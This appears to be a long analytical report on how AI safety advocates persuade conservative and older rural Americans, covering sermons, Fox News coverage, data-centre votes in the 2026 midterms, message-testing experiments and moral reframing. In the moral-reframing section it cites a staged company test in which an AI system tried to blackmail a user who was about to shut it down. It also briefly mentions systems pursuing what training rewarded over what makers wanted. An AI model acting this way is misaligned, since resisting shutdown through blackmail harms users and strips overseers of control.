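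Hutchinson began his sermon with the Book of Revelation, and told Mint that when people hear predictions of doom they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. This may make them more worried about AI but no more interested in regulating it, since someone who thinks AI fulfils a prophecy might see little point in a testing law. But churches have often campaigned on worldly matters, and in October 2026 the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI. We can't tell from either case which response is more common.

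Many churchgoers don't see AI as a threat to their faith. The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself* cites a Barna Group study in which 48 per cent of Christians said they would let AI help with their spiritual growth. Roy Moran, who starts churches in the Kansas City area, calls AI "just a tool" and praises its use in translating Scripture. An outsider who gave a talk about false gods at Moran's church would make a poor first impression.

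### Which of these speakers are tailoring?

Tailoring is deliberate, and the organisers of the two religious curricula clearly did it. Hutchinson didn't really tailor his argument, since he answered his congregation's questions as he has for half a century. He is an insider who reached a conclusion somewhat like the safety researchers' for his own reasons. Shewbirt seems to be another. Any columnist picks examples that readers will like, but Shewbirt wasn't translating an existing, more technical case for AI safety.

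Allen is harder to classify. His argument seems to be his own, but Bannon picked him as the speaker because he suited the audience, which is also a form of tailoring. Perriello is partly an outsider, with two degrees from Yale and his time at Stanford, and partly an insider who had represented much of the area in Congress. He tailored his message both when he stayed silent about AI, based on a wrong guess about what voters cared about, and when he used the lawnmower, based on having listened to them.

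Outsiders who copy these examples may not get the same results. Even if Hutchinson's sermon moved everyone in the building, a machine learning researcher from San Francisco who gave the same sermon would probably not have the same success, because the congregation has known Hutchinson for years and would wonder about the researcher's motives.

Insiders also have their own aims. Bannon appeared alongside Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026 (Nicastro, 2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*). Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, also spoke (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). The Future of Life Institute lists the assembly among its projects. "Pro-human" is nearly the opposite of a tailored message, because a socialist, a nationalist and a laboratory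 researcher can all use the same label. They can share it because it leaves open what humans need protection from, and they would presumably have to settle that before they could agree on a law.

### The case for AI, adapted for conservatives

People who want faster AI development adapt their arguments too. According to Gold, the companies generally argue that AI will create jobs, make people more productive and take over dull tasks, and that the companies will pay for the power their data centres use. Supporters also promise medical advances such as cures for cancer. This promise should appeal to older people, who are more hopeful than the young about AI in medical research.

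Some appeals to conservatives are much more specific. The Dossier's *Dear Conservatives* argues that people with left-wing or utilitarian views are building their values into AI, and that conservatives can prevent this only by taking part. This moral reframing neatly turns distrust of Silicon Valley into a reason to get involved with its products. But the writer is mainly addressing investors and entrepreneurs. A 60-year-old woman replied that she didn't disagree but couldn't see how she would have any say, since she doubted that AI learned much from being asked for a risotto recipe.

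Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* includes a religious version of the same appeal. Steele Billings, the president of Gloo AI, tells Christians that they shouldn't watch AI from the sidelines. His company sells AI to Christians, so he stands to gain if they take this advice.

The large AI companies have approached clergy themselves. In spring 2026 a Geneva-based interfaith group organised a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, where representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met leaders of several faiths. The Indian Express' *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* reports that the aim is to eventually produce principles that companies will follow, and that Anthropic has courted faith leaders more than its rivals have. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute saw "some aspect of PR" in the meeting, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with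 religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. He may be right, although one could suspect the same of his own organisation's grants to religious groups. The companies were at least asking the clergy for advice as well as trying to win them over.

Conservative television reaches far more people than any of these efforts. *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026) describes how Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain began pushing back against hostility to data centres as the midterm elections approached. According to Townhall's *Greg Gutfeld Just Tore Into the Anti-Data Center Panic* (2026), Gutfeld told viewers that California's almond orchards use 90 times more water than all the country's data centres, and that the centres' water isn't fit for drinking anyway. He then warned them not to let the Left do to AI what it had done to nuclear power in the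 1970s.

Gutfeld's first point is reasonable, but his second is doubtful. An AI company co-founder who interviewed Bannon for Blaze Media also thinks the worry about water is overblown. He says data centres account for about 0.2 per cent of national freshwater consumption, far less than golf courses. But he explains that data centres evaporate drinkable water to keep cool, which matters where water is scarce. He also notes that Bannon will talk to any reporter about AI draining the aquifers. Neither Gutfeld's argument nor Bannon's would help a farmer much in judging the risk to his own well.

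Unlike the comparison with almonds, the comparison with nuclear power shows viewers which side they belong on. *War Room* contributors and Fox Business hosts had themselves earlier voiced local people's complaints about data centres. The National Memo's *Data Center Battles Forcing Right-Wing Media To Cover Environmental Justice* quotes Fox Business host Brian Brenberg as saying that developers shouldn't be able to "suck up all the energy" and then call it capitalism. By July 2026 his colleague Maria Bartiromo was asking who was paying for the protests, less than a month after she had apologised for unsupported claims that China was funding opponents of a data centre in Utah.

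The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee sent the big AI companies a private memo warning that their "toxic brand" could lose the party a seat in Ohio. The memo suggested that Republicans gained when voters heard that Democratic opposition to data centres would make America lose the AI race to China. The National Memo's *Echoing Senate GOP Memo, Fox Targets 'Far Left' Data Center Opposition* describes a *Fox & Friends* segment, broadcast hours after the memo became public, that blamed the "far left" and brought up China. The article, which comes from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, treats the timing as a sign that Fox was following orders. But it mentions that Fox Business had regularly made both arguments before then.

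Collins (2026), in *Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning*, reports that Media Matters counted 39 pro-data-centre claims on Fox in the two weeks before the memo and 203 in the two weeks after. Trump went further than Fox. According to Nicastro, a conservative who favours restraints on AI, the president called AI risk a "HOAX", while his allies made beating China their main argument and blamed effective altruists for any doubts.

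These messages mostly focus on who is criticising data centres. They give a Republican who dislikes a nearby data centre a reason to think he is siding with the wrong people. That could well work better than facts about water, given how much party loyalty affects opinion on other issues. The argument is harder to make when Tucker Carlson and Candace Owens, two of the best-known commentators on the right, also criticise data centres. Nobody seems to have measured whether Fox's viewers changed their minds.

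Perriello writes that Leading the Future, an industry-funded political committee, and its affiliates spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. AI companies also put millions of dollars into Ohio races on both sides, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Common Dreams' *Data Center Opposition Helped Democrats Win* cites a count by the news site Semafor showing that their opponents spent over $90 million on 130 advertisements against technology companies or data centres. These sums show how much the spenders wanted to win, but not what the advertisements argued or whether viewers believed them.

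### Data centres in the November 2026 midterms

In the midterms, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, about half of them in Ohio, and the industry won only one. Reports give different totals because, as The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* explains, trackers counted different things and some results came in late. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), for example, cites 44 successful restrictions. Some were bans, and others only advised officials to act.

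The margins were large everywhere. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, reports that they averaged 49 percentage points, and that heavily Republican Edgewater in Florida and heavily Democratic Alhambra in California both voted for a ban. Rural and urban people seem to have felt much the same. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55 per cent of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, with little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas.

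The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has about 800 people. A data centre was already under way there, and local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce the town's revenue and discourage other businesses. Trish credits this argument with the industry's win, and it did at least suit its audience and come from people they knew. But the result in one small town isn't enough to show that the argument worked. Harwood's voters might have been friendlier to the project all along, or thought it too late to object.

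Candidates also campaigned on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and Brown won by about 5 points. These campaigns were mainly about land, electricity bills and tax breaks, not the risks of AI itself.

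Advocates were quick to connect data centres with AI. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres represented both rising energy prices and voters' fear that AI would replace them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) includes his comments and an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. The Free Press Journal describes the poll question as covering AI as well as data centres. If it did, the answers don't show which one voters had in mind.

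Exit polls have a more basic limitation: a voter can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change her vote. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres could truthfully say that they mattered to her. About two-thirds of the people who gave one of those two answers were Democrats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans who opposed local data centres still voted Republican.

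The Common Dreams article, by a Virginia state legislator, makes the boldest claim about data centres as an election issue. Of 60 congressional candidates who had taken seats from the other party or were on course to, 59 opposed data centres or wanted to regulate them heavily, and the legislator takes this as evidence that the position helped them win. This is evidence only if losing candidates were less likely to hold it. If nearly all Democrats held the position, nearly all the Democrats who won would hold it too, even if no voter cared about it.

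There were plenty of other reasons for Democrats to do well. *Rural Voters Play Decisive Role in Midterm Elections* (Perkins, 2026) attributes the rural shift away from Republicans to the war with Iran, tariffs and political corruption. A Marquette University poll found strong opposition to data centres in Wisconsin, but voters there still ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

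Perriello was among the losers. Beyer, in *Perriello concedes 5th District race to McGuire*, puts his margin of defeat at 2.2 points, with some ballots still uncounted, against the Republican John McGuire, who had won the seat by 15 points in 2024. Perriello's way of talking about AI may have helped narrow the gap, but he also campaigned against the war, tariffs and the closure of maternity units, in a good year for his party. In the governor's race in November 2025, the Republican had carried the same district by only 7.6 points. Races for different offices aren't strictly comparable, but more than half of the shift seems to have happened before Perriello launched his campaign.

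## Which arguments about AI move these audiences in tests?

Americans find arguments about jobs and children more compelling than arguments about human extinction, and older people seem to respond to them most strongly. In a randomised experiment with more than 11,000 people, a warning about jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to act by about 7 percentage points, but the researchers no longer detected the effect two months later. Conservatives and liberals responded in much the same way. We can't learn much about rural people from any of these tests.

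### Jobs and children first, extinction last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, the study asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

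The study used MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message on each, so a given message came up three or four times per person. In the simplest form of scoring, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as least compelling. The advantage of MaxDiff is that people have to choose between messages. With ordinary ratings, a polite respondent could give all 18 messages eight out of ten, which wouldn't show which ones they found more compelling.

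Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

The three messages about children scored about equally well, which suggests that people were responding to the subject more than to the wording. By contrast, a single message lowered the average score for mental health. In it, a user recalled that AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and people strongly disliked it. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about a subject, including extinction.

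In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although their abstract says it performed worst "across all demographics".

Among older respondents, those over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs. Most people of that age have retired, so they were presumably thinking about their children's and grandchildren's jobs. An advocate might therefore do better to ask the retired farmer what work his grandson will do than to discuss whether AI can drive a combine harvester.

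Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk did badly. These results complicate the usual summary of the study, that people don't want to hear about catastrophe, because weapons are a catastrophic risk too. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could cause mass death without escaping human control.

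The study is much less informative about rural people. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss differences by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not between city and countryside. They weighted their sample by region, but a region such as the South includes both large cities and farmland. In any case, a sample of this size would contain too few older rural people to give a reliable ranking.

The researchers are also campaigners. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's aim is to find ways to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

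The researchers take extinction seriously themselves and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail, though it would be natural to suspect them of finding what they expected. The choice of messages is a bigger worry, because people who already think an argument is unpersuasive may unintentionally test a weak version of it.

### What a ranking leaves out

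Respondents pick one winner and one loser on each MaxDiff screen, so some messages must score low even if all of them are persuasive. Suppose a message about jobs would raise support for safety tests by 5 points and a message about extinction would raise it by 3. The extinction message might well come last, even though it works. It might also come last if it had no effect or put people off the whole subject, and an advocate couldn't tell from the ranking which of these was true.

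The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If Trump voters particularly disliked messages about inequality and kept picking them as the least compelling, every other theme would rise in their ranking. Messages about weapons of mass destruction would rise too, even if Trump voters found them no more convincing than other voters did. So the result for Trump voters hints at a matching effect but doesn't measure it.

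Advocates can also combine several themes instead of picking one from a ranking. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a script that moved from current problems to future ones appealed to conservative and liberal men and women.

The top theme, jobs, also may not produce the most action. In focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues, people said they cared deeply about jobs, but few connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks that way could choose the jobs message as the most compelling of the four and then take a course rather than sign a petition. People are less likely to think that a child should deal with a manipulative chatbot alone, so messages about children may have an advantage that the scores don't measure.

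Forced choices cause more trouble when researchers word the options to favour one answer. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a Blue Rose Research survey that asked people to choose between two approaches to AI. One was helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits. The other was giving those companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF objects that the question presupposes a conflict between helping workers and helping companies. This seems fair, since respondents who wanted to do both had no way to say so. The wording also seems to favour the first option, because not many people will tell a pollster that they support companies profiting from layoffs.

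### Agreement with anonymous quotations

In a survey for the Institute for Family Studies that also covered liability and voting, Toscano and Stone showed voters five quotations about AI from public figures and asked whether they agreed with each. Voters didn't have to choose between arguments. The survey didn't name the speakers, so their reputations couldn't affect the answers.

The most popular quotation came from Pope Leo XIV, who said that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Sixty per cent of voters agreed. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, came second, with 44 per cent agreeing that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth".

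The three quotations in favour of AI did worse. Thirty-eight per cent agreed with Sam Altman's prediction that AI would speed up scientific progress, and 18 per cent disagreed. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wanted to cut red tape so that American companies could win; 35 per cent agreed with him and 21 per cent disagreed. People were almost evenly divided on the investor Marc Andreessen's view that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing.

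The Pope's sentence was the easiest to agree with. It doesn't mention a cost, a law or anyone who has done something wrong, so a farmer who agrees with it commits himself to very little, and even the head of an AI company could accept it. Hawley's quotation is more interesting because it is so hostile. He accuses AI of installing "a rich and powerful elite", yet more voters agreed with that quotation than with Altman's cheerful remarks about science.

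Still, voters who agreed with Hawley may have done so already, and without a control group we can't tell whether reading him changed anyone's mind. The percentages also cover voters in general, so they don't show whether his words suit conservatives better than liberals. About 44 per cent of voters took neither side on each of the quotations from Altman and Sacks, which suggests that many people haven't made up their minds.

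### Warnings about jobs

An early randomised experiment suggested that very short messages hardly change opinion about AI. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and improve lives, and showed others one saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". They also varied the pictures, which included household robots and frightening machines from films. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent among people who saw no message, 59 per cent among those who saw the positive message and 55 per cent among those who saw the negative one.

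A 3-point drop is small, but the message was only one sentence long. It also mentioned both extinction and vaguer dangers, so we can't tell which of them caused the drop. Researchers have since tested longer texts, including mock news articles of over 400 words. These give an argument more chance to persuade, but they also contain more facts, which makes it harder to separate the effect of framing from that of new information.

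For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote three statements about AI and automation and attributed them to an imaginary politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined parts of both and described the future as uncertain. In October and early November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of these statements or none. Everyone then answered questions about policy and said whether they would sign one of three petitions that resembled the statements.

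In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed people's responses, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
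| Willing to sign any of the petitions | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement clearly raised support for intervention. The balanced statement also raised support, even though it included the case for AI. An advocate speaking to older people, many of whom are hopeful about AI in medicine, can therefore admit that AI has benefits and still move them towards regulation, though perhaps not quite as far as a pessimistic argument would.

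Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce willingness to sign petitions, but the pessimistic statement, which an advocate of regulation would be more likely to use, had no significant effect. The advocate also has little reason to worry about the balanced statement, since almost all of the fall was in willingness to sign the petition in favour of promoting AI. The optimistic statement mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition.

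The effects on particular policies were less clear. Respondents could tick any number of nine policies, including stronger regulation of AI and social media, a universal income and a tax on robots, but not safety tests. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, perhaps because reading anything about AI made people readier to tick boxes. The tax on robots was an exception, since people who read the pessimistic statement clearly favoured it more than those who read the optimistic one. On the whole, the pessimistic statement did more to convince people that politicians should act than to change which policies they supported.

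The petitions were real ones on Change.org, but the table shows only how many people said they would sign, because the researchers couldn't trace signatures back to the statements. Almost 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign, and only about 3 per cent did. This gap weakens the results as evidence about behaviour. It is also a reason for caution about Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, which relies on people's own predictions of what would make them act.

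The effects in the experiment are probably larger than a politician could achieve in ordinary life. Unlike voters listening to the radio, respondents could reread the statement and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The statements may also have told many of them something new, since only about a quarter knew beforehand that chatbots work by prediction.

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no lasting differences in their views on policy. If these people were split evenly across the four groups, each group had about 750, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups was about 5 points. The researchers would probably have detected the full 7-point effect if it had lasted, but they could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points. A lot had also happened in between, including Trump's election.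 Even so, advocates have little reason to expect people to remember one short statement for long.

Battiston and colleagues also describe two related studies. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of AI doing the task they performed most often in their own jobs. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for redistribution. This result alone doesn't show that tailoring the videos helped, because a video about somebody else's job might have worked just as well. Borwein and colleagues (2024) found that promises to protect workers were less effective when the threat was automation or AI than when it was a different economic shock, such as offshoring. A speech that promises to protect workers from offshoring may therefore work less well if an advocate adapts it to AI.

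### Messages about energy and the environment

Since so many rural people are worried about data centres, advocates might also try arguments about energy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested two of these on 2,142 Americans. The negative message warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The positive one claimed that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Each message had two versions, one attributing the claims to scientists and the other to the news. A control group read neither message.

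The messages had large effects on the belief they addressed. On a scale from −100 to 100, people in the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average, or slightly positive. The positive message raised this rating by about 21 points, and the negative one lowered it by about 29.

The messages did much less to change views on regulation. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged about 42 on the same kind of scale in the control group, and the negative message raised it by 5.4 points. The shift in belief was more than five times as large. The 5.4-point increase is also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted an increase, so they tested only for that, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A test that allowed for a change in either direction would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

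One reason for the small effect may be that people in the control group already favoured regulation, leaving less room for support to rise. Another may be that learning a fact doesn't tell people what to do about it. A farmer who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity could conclude that the country needs more power stations. The positive message did better, raising support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by about 15 points. The researchers suggest this may be because the message and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings.

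The negative message had some effect on opinions about other subjects. People who read it became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by about 10.5 points, although the text was only about energy. They also became more pessimistic about its effect on their own lives and work, but these two results disappeared when the researchers left out the control variables. Readers of either message rated themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people hadn't thought about AI as both a drain on energy and a way of saving it.

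Whether the claims came from scientists or from the news affected only one of the many outcomes measured, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. But the two versions differed by only a few words, such as "scientific study" instead of "news article", and neither source was someone the reader knew, so this is a weak test of whether a neighbour or a pastor would be more persuasive.

Brodeur and colleagues' experiment also doesn't quite test the argument that rural people make about data centres. All the messages opened with climate change, one of the lesser worries of the parents in Toscano and Stone's survey, and none mentioned household electricity bills. A message about the farmer's own bill might have had a very different effect. The main results are averages for all participants, so they show that a message can work, but not that it works better for one group than another.

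### Telling people that AI isn't conscious

Some advocates want the public to worry less about AI taking over. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends ways to explain that AI can repeat and amplify social biases. The research involved 8,255 people, including 7,867 American adults in three survey experiments. In these experiments, treatment groups spent at least 30 seconds reading a short message, while a control group went straight to the questions.

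The FrameWorks Institute advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't aware or conscious the way humans are. In interviews and focus groups, people who had expected AI to take over society seemed reassured by this definition and began to talk about AI as a technology that humans control. The institute regards this as progress because it leaves more room to discuss how AI treats people in policing, child welfare and health insurance.

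An advocate concerned with catastrophic risk would see the same result as a problem. She could also object that it rests on a mistake, since something can be dangerous without being conscious, as viruses are. But the result is also useful to her. If some listeners fear AI only because they think it is conscious, a single sentence may end their fear, so she would do better to explain the danger in a way that doesn't depend on consciousness, for example by describing a system that does what its training rewarded instead of what its makers wanted.

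It is unclear how reliable the recommendations are, because the main report describes the effects without giving their size, and some of the evidence comes from small groups. In the pilot survey that compared definitions, 21 per cent of the 250 participants said that reading one had changed their understanding of AI.

The survey experiments were larger, but they tested many messages at once. In the second, the FrameWorks Institute compared 12 messages with the control group on what appear to be at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 60 comparisons. If no message had any effect, about three in 60 comparisons would still pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. But the institute says it looks for patterns across its methods, which makes it less likely to be misled by a single chance result.

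The experiments are also old for a subject that changes quickly. They ran from July 2022 to March 2023, and ChatGPT came out partway through. Participants who had never used a chatbot may have accepted a definition of AI that they would now dispute.

The main report gives no results by party, which is its biggest gap for conservative audiences. About 40 per cent of the participants were Republicans or leaned that way. Many of the messages mentioned harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and several appealed to justice or fairness. This wording might move Republicans as much as Democrats, or less, or in the opposite direction. An average for the whole sample could hide any of these effects, so advocates can't tell from the report whether the recommended wording would persuade conservatives.

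### Do conservatives or older people need a different argument?

Of these experiments, Battiston and colleagues' gives the most direct evidence on whether arguments work better when matched to the audience's politics. They found no significant differences by ideology, and the results were similar in all three countries. As far as this experiment shows, the warning about jobs works on people in general, including conservatives.

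The study could have missed a modest difference, even with such a large sample. If respondents had split evenly into left and right, the margin of error on the difference between the two sides' responses to the pessimistic statement would have been about 5 points. Among the Americans alone it would have been about 8, larger than the effect itself. But a small true difference would not be surprising, because American polls find Republicans and Democrats about equally worried about AI.

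People's existing beliefs about AI affected their responses more than their politics did. Before showing anyone a statement, the researchers asked respondents to describe in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs. It was mostly the initial optimists who became more likely to mention job losses after reading the pessimistic statement. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. People thus responded more to the statement that went against their existing views, probably because someone who already expects mass unemployment can't become much more pessimistic. Advocates may get more out of talking to optimists than to pessimists.

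Overall, the statements made people more likely to choose the balanced petition if they chose any. But among people over 65, Battiston and colleagues report that the statements increased polarisation, measured by how often people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. Older people are often undecided about AI, so they might take sides more readily once somebody gives them an argument. The result could also be chance, because the researchers looked at many groups and found the same pattern in only a few others, including people with negative feelings about technology.

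The best candidate for a matching effect is still Trump voters' interest in weapons of mass destruction. Testing it properly would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign Trump and Harris voters to see a message about weapons, a message about jobs or no message, then ask them all about the same safety law. They would need a large sample, and to learn about the retired farmer they would have to recruit older rural people deliberately. None of the researchers who ran these experiments discusses rural respondents separately.

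## Does appealing to the listener's own moral values persuade?

Appealing to listeners' own moral values sometimes persuades them, but less reliably than the first experiments suggested. In those experiments, conservatives became more supportive of liberal positions when the arguments appealed to loyalty or purity, and liberals became more supportive of conservative positions when the arguments appealed to fairness. Researchers who later tried to repeat the results with environmental messages mostly failed. One explanation is that campaigners misjudge what conservatives value most. Nearly all of this research concerns topics other than AI, and none of it covers older rural people separately.

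The technique draws on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. The theory sorts moral concerns into five groups. Care is about preventing suffering, and fairness is about equality and discrimination. Loyalty means putting one's own group first, authority means respecting tradition and people of high rank, and purity (or sanctity) means protecting what is clean or sacred. In surveys, liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, and the other three less strongly.

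The surveys show that conservatives value purity more than liberals do, but this doesn't mean that conservatives value purity more than preventing suffering. A conservative could care a great deal about all five moral values and still put compassion first.

An advocate who uses moral reframing argues for a position her listener would normally oppose by connecting it to a value he holds strongly. Feinberg and Willer think this works mainly because the listener comes to see the position as agreeing with his values. He might otherwise have dismissed it as something only the other side believes, but an argument based on his own convictions is harder to dismiss. He may also find the argument easier to follow.

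### One request in three versions

Suppose the advocate wants to reframe her request for independent safety tests. She could put the same two sentences in every version:

*In a staged test by the company that built it, an AI system tried to blackmail a user who was about to shut it down. Congress should require independent inspectors to test the most advanced AI systems before companies release them.*

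The first sentence is her factual claim and the second is her request. She then adds one of these:

| Value | What she adds |
|---|---|
| Care | "When a dangerous product goes on sale, ordinary families get hurt. We owe it to them to check first." |
| Loyalty | "Americans look out for one another. Companies that prosper here owe their fellow citizens an honest inspection." |
| Purity | "We keep filth out of our food and water. We should keep corrupt machines out of our homes." |

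The additions give different reasons for caring about the test but make no new claims about what AI has done. The word "corrupt" comes closest to doing so, because a listener might take it to mean that AI corrupts its users.

The loyalty version would be stronger if it claimed that safety tests would help America stay ahead of China, and the purity version if it claimed that chatbots corrupt children. But both are factual claims that need their own evidence, and adding them would mix new information with the appeal to values.

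### The founding experiments

The best-known evidence is a set of six studies that Feinberg and Willer published in 2015. In the first two, they looked at how people argue without guidance. They asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write a few sentences to persuade conservatives who opposed it, and offered those who succeeded a chance to win $50. About 74 per cent appealed to care or fairness, and only 9 per cent appealed to loyalty, authority or purity. About a third wrote something that contradicted conservative values, such as that the readers' religion should have no part in the country's laws.

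Conservatives did much the same. When 84 of them tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, 70 per cent appealed to conservative values and 8 per cent to liberal ones.

People are better at recognising a reframed argument than at writing one. When Feinberg and Willer showed other participants a reframed argument beside an ordinary one, 64 per cent of liberals and 85 per cent of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side, although a few said they still wouldn't use it.

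The other four studies tested whether reframed arguments work. Each had about 260 to 310 participants, most of whom read opinion articles of around 300 words. The table shows how much more the target audience supported the position after reading the reframed article, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Position | Reframed argument | Audience | Against the usual moral argument | Against a neutral article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
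| Affordable Care Act | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Conservatives | +0.38 | No comparison |
| High military spending | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | Liberals | +0.52 | No comparison |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Conservatives | +0.58 | +0.52 |
| English as official language | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Liberals | No comparison | +0.42 |

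All the differences are in the predicted direction, and half a point is a lot on a five-point scale. In the two studies that included a neutral article, about the history of skiing or of neckties, support was higher after the reframed argument than after the neutral article.

The individual results are uncertain, however. For same-sex marriage, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from the neutral article runs from 0.02 to 1.02, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about one point. The purity article's effect on support for universal health care in general was smaller and not statistically significant.

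Feinberg and Willer's estimates for conservatives apply to people who weren't very conservative. They estimated the effects for people one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, and their samples leaned left. On a scale where 4 means moderate and 7 means very conservative, that is about 4.7 in the health care study and 4.9 in the marriage study. A farmer who calls himself very conservative might respond differently.

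To test their explanation, Feinberg and Willer asked people in the marriage study how much the article resonated with their values. Conservatives rated the loyalty article higher than the fairness article, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in their support. This fits the idea that people come to see the position as agreeing with their values. But people may also say an article fits their values because it has just convinced them, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

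The technique also seemed to reduce support for candidates. About ten weeks before the presidential election, Völkel and Feinberg (2016), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, showed 397 people one of two messages opposing Donald Trump. The loyalty message accused him of dodging the draft during the Vietnam War and of putting his own interests above the country's. The fairness message accused him of discriminating against Muslims. On a scale from 0 to 100, conservatives who read the loyalty message rated their likelihood of voting for him 19 points lower than those who read the fairness message. In a second study, of 392 people, liberals supported Hillary Clinton less after a fairness message against her than after a loyalty message.

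A 19-point difference is very large for one short message, though the confidence interval runs from 6 to 32. The Trump study had no neutral group, so some of the difference could have come from conservatives rallying to him after reading the fairness message. The two messages also made different accusations. Conservatives who hadn't known about the draft might have been responding to that fact rather than to the moral appeal. An advocate who kept her facts constant, as in the example about safety tests, might see a much smaller effect.

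AI safety doesn't suit moral reframing well, because the technique is meant for positions that the audience would normally oppose, and about half of Republicans already say that the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the marriage study, neither article had a detectable effect on liberals, probably because nearly all of them already supported same-sex marriage. Republican support for regulating AI isn't nearly that high, so it has room to rise. But if the farmer already agrees with the advocate and just cares more about diesel, a better moral argument may not help much.

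### Attempts to repeat the results

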